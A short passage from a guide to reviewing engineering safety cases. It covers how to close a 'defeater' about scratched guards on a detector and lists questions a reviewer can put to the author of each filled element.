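The remaining doubt is that older guards may have more scratches. The team adds "no guard is more than six months old" to the deployment assumptions log, and the maintenance staff record each replacement under G6.4. The reviewer can then close the defeater but should keep it in the safety case, along with the test and the changes that resolved it. Otherwise, someone who later orders a cheaper guard would have no warning that the detector depends on the guard.

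### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to the author of any filled element:

- What result in the cited document supports this claim, and does it apply to the current version of the component?
- Could this justification go unchanged into the safety case for a different product?
- Which hazards at this site have no place in the pattern, and have the people who work there looked for them?
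- Does the evidence show how the component behaves, or only that people followed a procedure?
- Which results did the team leave out, and did it set the rule for excluding them before it saw them?
- What result would have led the team to withdraw the claim?
- Which recorded doubts led to a change, and which are still open?
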